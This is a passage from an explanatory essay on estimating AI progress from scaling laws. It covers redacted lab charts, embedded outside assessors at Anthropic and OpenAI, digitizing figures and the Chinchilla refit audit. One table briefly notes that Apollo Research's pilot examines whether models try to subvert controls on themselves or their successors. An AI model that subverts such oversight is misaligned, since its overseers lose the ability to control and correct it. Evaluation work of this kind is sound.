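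Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10^23 FLOP under the older rule, using about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens. It then trains a successor with 10^24 FLOP under Chinchilla's rule, using about 96 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens. The reducible loss falls from 0.274 to 0.143, so an outsider who joins the two points gets α = 0.28. Over this range, α is only about 0.13 under the older rule and 0.18 under Chinchilla's. The outsider would expect the next halving of the reducible loss to take 11 times the compute, when it would take about 49 times.

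Changes in training data also make these estimates less reliable. According to *InfoLaw* (2026), a traditional scaling law needs new experiments and a new curve for each data mixture. Where the mixture and the amount of repetition mattered, a traditional law fitted to small models also predicted lower losses than larger models achieved.

Some changes to the training recipe matter less. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) compared seven optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. The shape of the training curve depended on the optimizer, but with the learning rate tuned for each amount of data, the loss fell as roughly the one-third power of the data for all seven. Separate teams can also agree closely when they use the same formula. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*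 (2026) derived loss exponents of about 0.048 and 0.052 from other published work, close to the 0.050 of the main 2020 law.

A forecaster may also want the line through successive models because it includes the better methods that a company will presumably keep finding. That line is reasonable to use as a trend in the company's overall progress, but it is a poor guide to the effect of compute alone. It may also include gains that won't recur, since a company can correct a bad allocation rule only once.

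### What published papers leave out

Academic researchers publish scaling laws so that others can use them, and even they often omit what a reader would need. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling and drew up a checklist for authors from what they found missing:

| What the paper provides | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the equation | 36 |
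| A description of the evaluation | 29 |
| A description of how the authors fitted the curve | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved models | 17 |

Fifteen papers do not explain how they counted parameters or operations, the kind of detail that changed Porian and colleagues' exponent by 0.13. Many also omit the number of data points behind each fit. When Li and colleagues tried to fit the 2020 team's formula, the optimal amount of training data kept coming out as a single data point. They suspect this is partly because the 2020 paper reports so little about its procedure.

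Missing details do not always matter. In the same tests, leaving the embedding layers (which turn tokens into numbers) out of the compute count hardly changed the fit, while omitting them from the parameter count changed it substantially for one set of models. But readers need to know what is missing to judge whether it matters, and a redacted chart provides much less of that information than a scientific paper.

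### Wider intervals and ratios

Forecasters can accept most of these criticisms and still publish estimates if they widen their intervals and rely on ratios instead of absolute values. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. The study repeated the Chinchilla analysis with different versions of the models' parameter counts, then deliberately added errors to the counts. The main results held up despite sizable errors, although additive or systematic ones could tilt the otherwise flat trend in tokens per parameter.

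An error that multiplies every compute figure by the same factor cancels out of a ratio, which is why Ord could use a chart with no units. An error that changes with scale, like the missing last layer in the 2020 case, does not cancel. A forecaster can therefore use ratios when the axis numbers have been deleted, but the ratios can still be wrong if training changed in a way the forecaster can't see.

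Wider intervals help only if they reflect how much results differ between training setups. Slightly widening the statistical interval of 0.82 to 0.85 would still have left it far from 0.50. An interval that reflects those differences may be too wide for some purposes but still useful for others. For the laboratory whose compute grows fivefold a year, an α anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15 rules out getting from 0.90 to 0.70 within two years through compute alone, though the date remains uncertain by more than five years.

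## The case for withholding data and admitting assessors

A forecaster working from a published chart can't see whether the laboratory dropped a weak run, changed its optimizer or left a layer out of its compute count, but someone with access to the laboratory's records could check. Laboratories argue that publishing those records would do harm, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to show more of them to outside assessors. The assessors publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as the company allows, and readers have to take the rest on trust.

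### Why laboratories redact

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". When Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment, it said it was removing information that could speed up other developers.

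The Chinchilla study shows how much rivals can gain from a publication. DeepMind did more than 400 training runs, and every competitor could then apply the corrected rule for dividing compute between model size and training data without repeating them. Even a curve of loss against compute, with no other details, would be useful. If Anthropic's curve fell well below a rival's, the rival would learn that a better recipe exists and roughly how much compute it saves, which would help the rival decide how much effort to put into finding it.

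Anthropic can defend this secrecy on safety grounds too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and helping rivals catch up would work against a slowdown. But a company protecting its profits or hiding bad news would make many of the same cuts. Readers of a redacted page can't tell these motives apart, but an assessor who has read the original often can.

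Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that assessors must work inside the laboratory. It points out that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using it internally for months. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model.

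### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the fullest trial of this approach so far. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from mid-August to late October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half employees working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

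The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

Adding models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies', which would explain the gap.

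Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The AECI data alone would hardly justify an estimate of two. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it is allowed to publish only part of its argument and that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case.

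Readers of the public version can tell roughly where the redactions are. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes several of them. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. The table combines this account with those of Mowshowitz, Lorica, Bot Mutiny and the LessWrong user dprkay.

| Question | What METR could publish | What Anthropic redacted |
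|---|---|---|
| How much faster is progress? | The AECI chart, with some models unnamed, and METR's estimates | A wide range of other evidence for a speed-up |
| Is AI the cause? | A guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration | METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, and a non-AI factor that one Anthropic researcher favored |
| Is training compute the cause? | METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation | Internal compute data that METR reviewed |
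| Will progress keep accelerating? | The finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent it over the next year | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

The statement about training compute is the most useful one for a forecaster. Readers can't tell from the chart whether Anthropic had simply begun to increase its training compute faster, but METR could rule that out because it had seen the compute data. Without the figures, outsiders still can't estimate how much each model gained from compute.

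An assessor with the data still has to interpret it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff on the project judged the speed-up to be about twofold. Another team with the same access might have reached a different figure.

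### The public and private risk reports

METR's companion review found that Anthropic's public and private statements differed. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 acknowledged that AI was speeding up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

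METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures for one leading indicator. The public wording, "less than two", would also have fit an acceleration of 1.3. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold acceleration. As Cotra summarizes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from more compute or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has already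 crossed it.

Competition is a weak reason for leaving out the sentence about uncertainty, because a rival could learn very little from the admission that a speed-up might exceed 2. It could learn much more from Anthropic's training compute. The public knows about the omission only because an assessor read both versions.

The public did have to wait for METR's review. The risk report covered events up to July 15, and the review appeared almost four months later, on November 5. If progress has doubled in speed, Anthropic's models improved as much in that time as they previously would have in more than seven months.

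### What outsiders did with the anonymized chart

METR could include unreleased models in its AECI chart by hiding their names. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone are compatible with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, and no other change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models do not fit that explanation. Including them also helped raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

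dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw the chart under different assumptions. Allowing both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterward fitted the data quite well, with the new slope 1.63 times the old one. Because researchers need time to benefit from a new model, dprkay also tried starting the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, which gave 1.69.

A one-time jump in scores lowers the estimated trend because it accounts for part of the rise. Suppose scores used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 in the latest year. If the whole increase came from a faster trend, the trend is 1.9 times as fast, and a forecaster would predict another 19 points next year. If a one-time jump added 3 of those points, the trend added 16 and is only 1.6 times as fast, so the forecaster would predict 16.

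The estimated rate of progress also depends on which models are included. When dprkay left out Mythos and the smaller Sonnet models released alongside Opus, the recent Opus models were improving by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. If both trends continued, the Opus line would soon overtake the Mythos line, so at least one slope has to change. Opus may have been improving faster because Anthropic was training it on the output of Mythos, which would let it catch up quickly for a while. dprkay tentatively concludes that progress is now about twice as fast as before, but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026.

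dprkay's guesses about the unnamed models rest on scores as well as dates. "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early" differ from the released models that share their dates by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. That they are other versions of those models is plausible, though companies can also finish unrelated models at about the same time.

Anthropic could answer one of dprkay's questions by publishing the compute figures for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview scored so much higher than Opus 4.7 that an unusual increase in compute seems the natural explanation, but METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on the earlier compute trend and Opus 4.7 well below it.

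### Calculations from METR's conclusions

Other outsiders have used METR's conclusions as inputs to their own models. Cotra started from the twofold acceleration and estimated how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. If training compute is growing no faster than before, better methods must account for the entire acceleration in effective compute. Suppose compute and methods each used to supply half of the growth. Methods must now improve three times as fast:

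(2 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 3

Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for the acceleration in methods. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so doubling their labor doesn't double the rate of discovery. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that acceleration, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

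The squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 or 3. With the same equal split between compute and methods, 1.3 implies that labor increased by a factor of about 2.6, and 3 implies a factor of 25, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. Its agreement with the staff's reports supports it less than it appears to, because so many other answers were possible.

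Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and this extra compute also speeds up progress. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If both inputs double, progress doubles, but labor contributes only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. After accounting for the extra compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration and says the result does not depend on this equation.

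METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the dispute, because a laboratory can increase its compute for experiments without using more to train its main models. METR may well have seen evidence that resolves the question Tadepalli raises, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. The answer affects policy, since Tadepalli argues that a larger role for R&D compute strengthens the case for regulations that restrict it.

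### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR did most of its work on the assessment before Anthropic announced a broader arrangement on October 15. Anthropic now gives six METR employees what it calls employee-like access, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

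In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilots fall short of what Altman promised.

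Two of the assessors have published their terms, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They differ considerably from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks | Four months |
| Access | "Employee-like", according to Anthropic | A handful of models, including at least one internal model, and selected evaluations and documents | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits |
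| Subject | Risk assessments | OpenAI's own tests of model alignment | Whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors |
| Publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can use this to judge the investigation even when they can't see the evidence.

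The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seriously limits anyone tracking the pace of progress. Under the same rule, METR could not have plotted Anthropic's unreleased models, which helped show that the recent acceleration was more than a single jump. The announced subjects of OpenAI's pilots are also alignment, safeguards and monitoring, none of which would have an assessor check how OpenAI's loss depends on compute.

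Outsiders cannot check Google DeepMind's claim about its pace of progress. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up, saying that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. That may be right, but the score could also be the start of an acceleration. Outsiders would need the index's data to test either possibility, as dprkay did with the AECI chart.

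### Who can check the assessor

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there, while a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

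METR's record offers some reassurance that it is willing to disagree. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. In November it published the discrepancy over the factor of 2. A captured assessor would probably have done neither. But this record doesn't resolve the objections about staffing and authority, and it is little evidence of how METR would fare if its findings threatened to stop a major release.

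Assessors may also leave the redactions themselves unexamined. METR used non-public evidence, including answers to more than two dozen questions, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep such evidence out of its report. Readers could easily assume that an assessor who accepts a report's conclusions has also approved its omissions.

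Confidential access does not have to lead to heavy redaction. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies, and each company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. The public report had no important redactions except those METR noted. The November assessment dealt with a more sensitive question, since evidence about why research is speeding up could show rivals how to speed up their own.

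METR's work gave the public a better account of Anthropic's progress than the company had provided, and it ruled out an explanation that outsiders could not have tested. One trustworthy check may be enough for a claim such as "training compute is not growing faster", which an assessor can read almost directly from the records. But the claim that AI caused 80% of an acceleration depends on judgment, and METR's uncertainty about the evidence is a good reason to want a second opinion.

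A second assessor could check the first one's conclusions without the evidence being published. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full METR report and whatever else Anthropic knows about the acceleration. OpenAI has agreed to a more modest arrangement, in which Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will be able to compare the conclusions with the evidence, though it is part of OpenAI's own governance.

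## How accurately data can be read off a published figure

Embedded assessors can look up a laboratory's numbers, but most outsiders have only its graphs. If a graph's axes are numbered, outsiders can digitize it, turning each point back into data, usually with only small errors. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers used digitized data to show that one of the Chinchilla study's formulas was wrong. The formula had been published two years earlier, and many others had relied on it.

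### From positions to values

A bitmap image, such as a PNG or JPEG, is a grid of colored pixels, so a reader can locate a point only to within about a pixel. A PDF or SVG file can contain vector graphics, which are instructions to draw a shape at given coordinates. *Vector graphics extraction and analysis of electrical resistance data in Nature* (2022) explains that these coordinates are usually much more precise than positions read from a bitmap. The file also has an instruction for every point, so a reader can recover even points completely hidden under others.

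To convert positions into values, the reader needs two positions on the axis, x₁ and x₂, with known values. On a logarithmic compute axis with values C₁ and C₂ at those positions, a point at x has compute C:

log C = log C₁ + (log C₂ − log C₁) × (x − x₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

If a logarithmic axis has ticks for 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP at pixels 100 and 300, a point at pixel 250 represents 10^21.5, or about 3.2×10^21 FLOP. Each order of magnitude spans 100 pixels, so an error of one pixel changes the compute by about 2.3% (a factor of 10^0.01). If 300 pixels on a linear axis cover 0.3 units of loss, one pixel is 0.001, and the drop from GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 to GPT-4's 0.91 covers 80 pixels.

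Errors of this size barely affect the scaling exponent α. Suppose two models differ tenfold in compute and have reducible losses of 0.400 and 0.3565, which gives α = 0.050. If the reader misplaces both losses by a full pixel in opposite directions, the estimate becomes 0.048 or 0.052. Misplacing both compute values in opposite directions changes the estimate by about 0.001.

Calibration errors affect every point at once. Schaeffer and colleagues added errors to Chinchilla's model sizes like those a badly calibrated axis would cause. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed the constant A but left the exponent for model size almost unchanged. Stretching the logarithmic scale by a factor s divided that exponent by s. It is therefore best to calibrate from ticks that are far apart, because a one-pixel mistake stretches the scale by 1% when the ticks are 100 pixels apart but by only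 0.25% when they are 400 apart.

### Tests against the original data

Researchers in other fields have compared digitized values with the originals. *Contextualizing the biological relevance of standardized high‐resolution respirometry to assess mitochondrial function* reports an error of 0.85% for 80 values digitized from the research team's own earlier papers. Small values can be less accurate because a one-pixel error is a larger share of the value. In *A Global Oceanic Dataset of Dissolved Organophosphate Esters*, which collects measurements of chemicals in seawater, digitized values were 94 to 100% of the true value for high concentrations but 100 to 120% for low ones.

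A test from public health is closer to what AI forecasters do. Turner, Korevaar and colleagues (2023), in *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted*, used 43 published time series for which they also had the original data. Four people digitized bitmap copies of the graphs, calibrating each axis from its outermost ticks. The researchers then fitted straight lines to the data before and after an event, such as a new drunk-driving law, and estimated the jump and the change in slope. The four people made some mistakes, mostly because of flaws in the graphs, but the mistakes did not materially change the estimates. Forecasters use a similar breakpoint fit to test whether AI progress has sped up. Their task is harder in one respect because they often have to estimate the date of the change, which Turner and colleagues took from the papers.

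AI models are less reliable at reading graphs by eye. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on reading single values from figures in biology papers. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, was within 5% of the true value on 87.5% of questions and within 2% on 73.8%. Errors often came from logarithmic axes. For example, one answer was 300 for a point at about 253, 19% too high. Models also tended to report the nearest labeled tick. When a bar reached 4.99 on an axis whose last label was 4, eight of the sixteen answered 4.

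Dense scatter plots are harder to read accurately. In *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*, Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026) had five models list every point in such plots. In real figures, the share of listed points that matched an actual point was 10 to 22 percentage points lower in the last quarter of the output than in the first. Some models filled in regular grids of invented points, and all five put points in empty areas. Software that checks only the format of the output would accept these points. For a vector figure, a short program that reads the coordinates from the file avoids the problem.

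### The audit of Chinchilla

For the third of its estimates of the allocation exponent, the Chinchilla team fitted a formula that separates the effects of the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here α describes only the effect of model size, and β the effect of data. If the developer chooses the best N and D for each budget, the exponent for compute is αβ/(α + β).

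Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they extracted it from a scatter plot in the Chinchilla paper. Each point represents a trained model, with compute on the horizontal axis, model size on the vertical axis and loss shown by color. They downloaded the PDF, converted it to SVG and wrote a program to read each point's position and color. The number of training tokens is not shown in the figure, but it can be calculated from the other values because compute is about six times the model size times the number of tokens.

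The loss was the least precise of the three values. The color scale has 256 shades and runs logarithmically from 2.00 to 5.00, so adjacent shades differ by about 0.36% in loss, which is 0.007 at a loss of 2 and 0.018 at a loss of 5. The audit estimates the resulting error at about 0.01, rising to 0.015 for the highest losses. That is about ten times the one-pixel error on the linear axis described earlier.

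The program recovered 245 points, although the Chinchilla team had trained more than 400 models. Since a vector file keeps covered points, the others were presumably never in the plot. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five models that had very little training text for their size and unusually high losses, then fitted the formula to the remaining 240:

| Parameter | Chinchilla paper | Audit's refit | Standard error of the refit |
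|---|---|---|---|
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

B differs the most, but its standard error is so large that the difference is not significant. The differences in E and β are highly significant. The new exponents raise the compute exponent from about 0.155 to 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute rather than 88 times.

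The published formula fitted the extracted points poorly, missing them by 0.05 on average. That is more than three times the largest error that Besiroglu and colleagues expected from reading the colors. Their refit was closer for 90% of the points. The published formula also implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit gives about 20, the ratio the Chinchilla team had used to train its model.

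The published confidence intervals were a further sign of trouble. For the allocation exponent *a*, which equals β/(α + β), the paper gave an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455, a width of 0.001. The audit's own 80% interval was about 0.05 wide. The width of an interval shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training runs, so making it 50 times narrower takes 50², or 2,500, times the runs:

240 × 2,500 = 600,000

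The Chinchilla team had probably done fewer than 500 runs. The estimate of how many runs the published interval would require is rough, because the audit rounded its standard error up from 0.018 to 0.02. Without that rounding, the estimate is about 510,000. The published limits are rounded too. If the interval was really 0.002 wide, about 150,000 runs would have been enough, which is still hundreds of times more than the team probably did.

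### What had gone wrong

A poor fit to digitized data could come from bad digitizing or from an error in the original plot. Zhang and colleagues found eight figures that did not match the data their authors had released. In their first version, Besiroglu and colleagues raised the possibility of a plotting mistake, but their revised version, from May 2024, traced the problem to how the Chinchilla team had fitted and reported the formula.

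The main cause was an optimizer that stopped too early. The optimizer adjusts the parameters step by step until further steps barely improve the fit. The Chinchilla team had averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. This divided every improvement by the number of runs, so the optimizer reached its stopping threshold before it had found the best fit. When Besiroglu and colleagues made the same mistake with their extracted data, they got the published formula, which is strong evidence that the extraction was accurate. Early stopping would also explain the narrow intervals. The Chinchilla team had estimated them by refitting the formula to random subsets of the data, and an optimizer that always stops near the same place gives nearly the same answer for each subset.

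The other cause was rounding. The paper printed β as 0.28, so the unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.275 to 0.285. For a model trained on 10 billion tokens, the data term B/D^β is 0.65 if β is 0.28 but 0.58 if β is 0.285. Rounding alone could shift the predicted loss by 0.07, more than the average misfit of 0.05. Schaeffer and colleagues also name the optimizer and the rounding as the causes.

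Other researchers had already used the faulty numbers. Besiroglu and colleagues list studies of inference costs, carbon emissions and the supply of training data, as well as several of Epoch AI's own. One of the Epoch AI studies was Villalobos and Atkinson's work on trading training compute for inference compute, which Ord later used in his million-fold estimate for RL.

### A dispute over the audit's own extraction

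*Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024), on the Shape of Code blog, repeated the extraction directly from the PDF. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) found that converting a PDF to SVG discards roughly 10 to 14 bits of precision, which makes coordinates at least a thousand times coarser. The lost precision did no harm in this case, because the blog's compute values agreed with the audit's to five decimal places.

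The model sizes, however, seemed to differ by about 10%. The vertical axis has labels but no tick marks, so Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that the middle of each label marked its value. The blogger instead calibrated the axis using its top edge, at 100 billion parameters, and a dashed line labeled "40B", and concluded that the team had misjudged the height of the labels.

But "40B" is a rounded number. The line marks the best model size that the Chinchilla team's formula predicted for Gopher's compute budget. After Besiroglu told the blogger that the line was probably at 39.5 or 39.6 billion, the blogger checked the figure's other panel and got 39.554 billion. The audit's coordinates give the same figure. They put the line 39.241 units below the 100 billion mark, on a scale of 97.418 units per order of magnitude:

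100 billion × 10^(−39.241/97.418) ≈ 39.55 billion

The audit's calibration was therefore probably right. The blogger's two reference points were only 0.4 orders of magnitude apart, but the smallest models are more than three orders of magnitude below the upper point. Extending the scale that far turned a 1.1% rounding error in the label into an error of nearly 10%.

The blog post's refit with its "corrected" sizes still shows how little such an error would have mattered. In the main fit, A rose from 514.0 to 548.5, while E, α and β stayed the same to two decimal places. When Shape of Code repeated the fit on random resamples of the data, E was 1.80, α was 0.33 and β was 0.37, all within one standard error of the audit's values. The published β of 0.28 is still far below the refitted value.

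### Larger sources of error

Decisions about which data to include affected the results more. When Besiroglu and colleagues restored the five omitted models, which made up only 2% of the points, β rose from 0.37 to 0.45. The reported formula still fitted poorly, but the estimate of β depended much more on those five models than on the position of a label.

The original paper was also unclear about model size. Schaeffer and colleagues compared versions of its parameter counts that differ by up to 15.2%, though the choice of version hardly changed the fit. Deciding which parameters to count can matter far more, and a reader with a perfect copy of the data still could not tell which count to use. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Pearce and Song's finding that including the embedding layers raised the exponent for model size from 0.135 to 0.366.

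Sampling error also remains after careful digitizing. For training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, the audit's refit is compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. More precise coordinates would hardly narrow that range, but more training runs, especially large ones, would.

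## What can be recovered when axis numbers are missing

Besiroglu and colleagues could audit Chinchilla because the figure they used had numbers on its axes, which laboratories often remove. What can be recovered without them depends on which numbers are missing, and the scaling law L = E + A·C^(−α) is simple enough to work this out for each case. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if noise-free data would determine its value. With real data, even an identifiable quantity can be impossible to estimate precisely enough to be useful.

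### Compute in relative units

A laboratory can hide its budget by dividing every compute figure by the same secret number K and publishing only the results, c = C/K. Substituting K·c for C gives

L = E + A·(K·c)^(−α) = E + (A·K^(−α))·c^(−α)

The floor E and the exponent α are the same as before. Only the constant in front has changed, and it now equals the reducible loss of a model with c = 1. Readers who fit this curve can recover E and α but can't separate A from K.

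A forecaster usually doesn't need A, because lowering the reducible loss from R₁ to R₂ takes (R₁/R₂)^(1/α) times the compute, and neither A nor K appears in that expression.

This works only if K is the same for every model and the laboratory adds nothing to the figures. Schaeffer and colleagues show that adding a constant to every model size raises the fitted exponent and subtracting one lowers it. The same happens with compute. If three runs used 1, 10 and 100 units and a laboratory includes one unit of fixed overhead in each, readers see 2, 11 and 101. The hundredfold range now looks about fiftyfold, so a fall in reducible loss that implies α = 0.050 appears to imply 0.059. Readers make the same kind of error by assuming that an unnumbered linear axis starts at zero when it doesn't.

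### The GPT-4 figure

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known chart in relative units. It shows the final loss of GPT-4 and a series of smaller models on code from OpenAI's own codebase, which was not in the training data. The loss axis has numbers, and the compute axis is scaled so that GPT-4 equals 1. OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible term to the smaller models, each of which used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its prediction of GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and the prediction was accurate.

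OpenAI did not publish the fitted constants, but outsiders can estimate them. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* used software to find the circles in the figure and fitted scaling laws to their positions. In principle, such a fit recovers α, E and the reducible loss of GPT-4 on this code. A forecaster can also use it to calculate how many times GPT-4's compute OpenAI would have needed to reach a lower loss with the same methods.

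The successful prediction is also better evidence than a good fit would be, because the smaller models used far less compute than GPT-4. If OpenAI had the right E but an exponent 0.005 too high, extrapolating over four orders of magnitude would have made its prediction for GPT-4's reducible loss about 4.5% too low. The evidence is somewhat weaker because OpenAI chose to publish a prediction that had succeeded.

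The figure doesn't give GPT-4's compute in FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate of it could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction. That error affects any forecast in FLOP, but not a forecast that the next step takes ten times GPT-4's compute.

An outsider also cannot work out GPT-4's size or how much text it was trained on, because a scaling law in compute alone does not include how a developer divides compute between the two. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits such a law to the lowest loss at each compute level, regardless of model size, amount of text or training settings. Readers of OpenAI's chart have to assume that the small models on it were close to the best possible for their compute.

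The constants also apply only to this code and these training methods. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) stresses that an exponent describes the model family researchers measured, over the range they fitted. Both the exponent and the floor may differ for other text, or for the models OpenAI trained in 2026.

### A compute axis with no tick spacing

A chart can hide more by leaving out the ticks as well. Suppose the compute axis is logarithmic, and let x be a model's position on it, measured in chart widths. If the chart covers w orders of magnitude, starting from a compute of C₀, then C = C₀·10^(wx) and

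L = E + (A·C₀^(−α))·10^(−αwx)

Readers can fit E and the product αw, but any value of α fits equally well if they choose w to match.

For example, suppose the fitted reducible loss falls by 21% across the chart, so αw = 0.1. If the chart covers one order of magnitude of compute, α is 0.10 and halving the reducible loss takes about a thousand times the compute. If it covers two, α is 0.05 and halving takes about a million times the compute. If it covers four, α is 0.025 and halving takes about a trillion times the compute. In each case the reducible loss halves after about three more chart widths, but the reader can't tell how much compute that represents without knowing how many orders of magnitude the chart covers.

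The ratio of two exponents can still be recovered because the unknown w cancels. If one training method has αw = 0.1 and a second on the same axis has αw = 0.2, the second's exponent is twice as large, whatever range the axis covers. Ord relied on this when he compared slopes in OpenAI's two unnumbered o1 panels.

One known ratio of compute is enough to restore the exponent. If a laboratory says that one plotted model used ten times the compute of another, the distance between them is one order of magnitude. Unlabeled ticks can also reveal the scale. Many plotting programs mark 2 through 9 between powers of ten, and these ticks bunch together toward the next power, so readers can see where each order of magnitude begins. Evenly spaced ticks are less helpful because they could mark factors of ten or factors of two. A date axis is less useful than an unnumbered compute axis because the yearly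 growth rate of compute can change along the curve.

### A loss axis with no numbers

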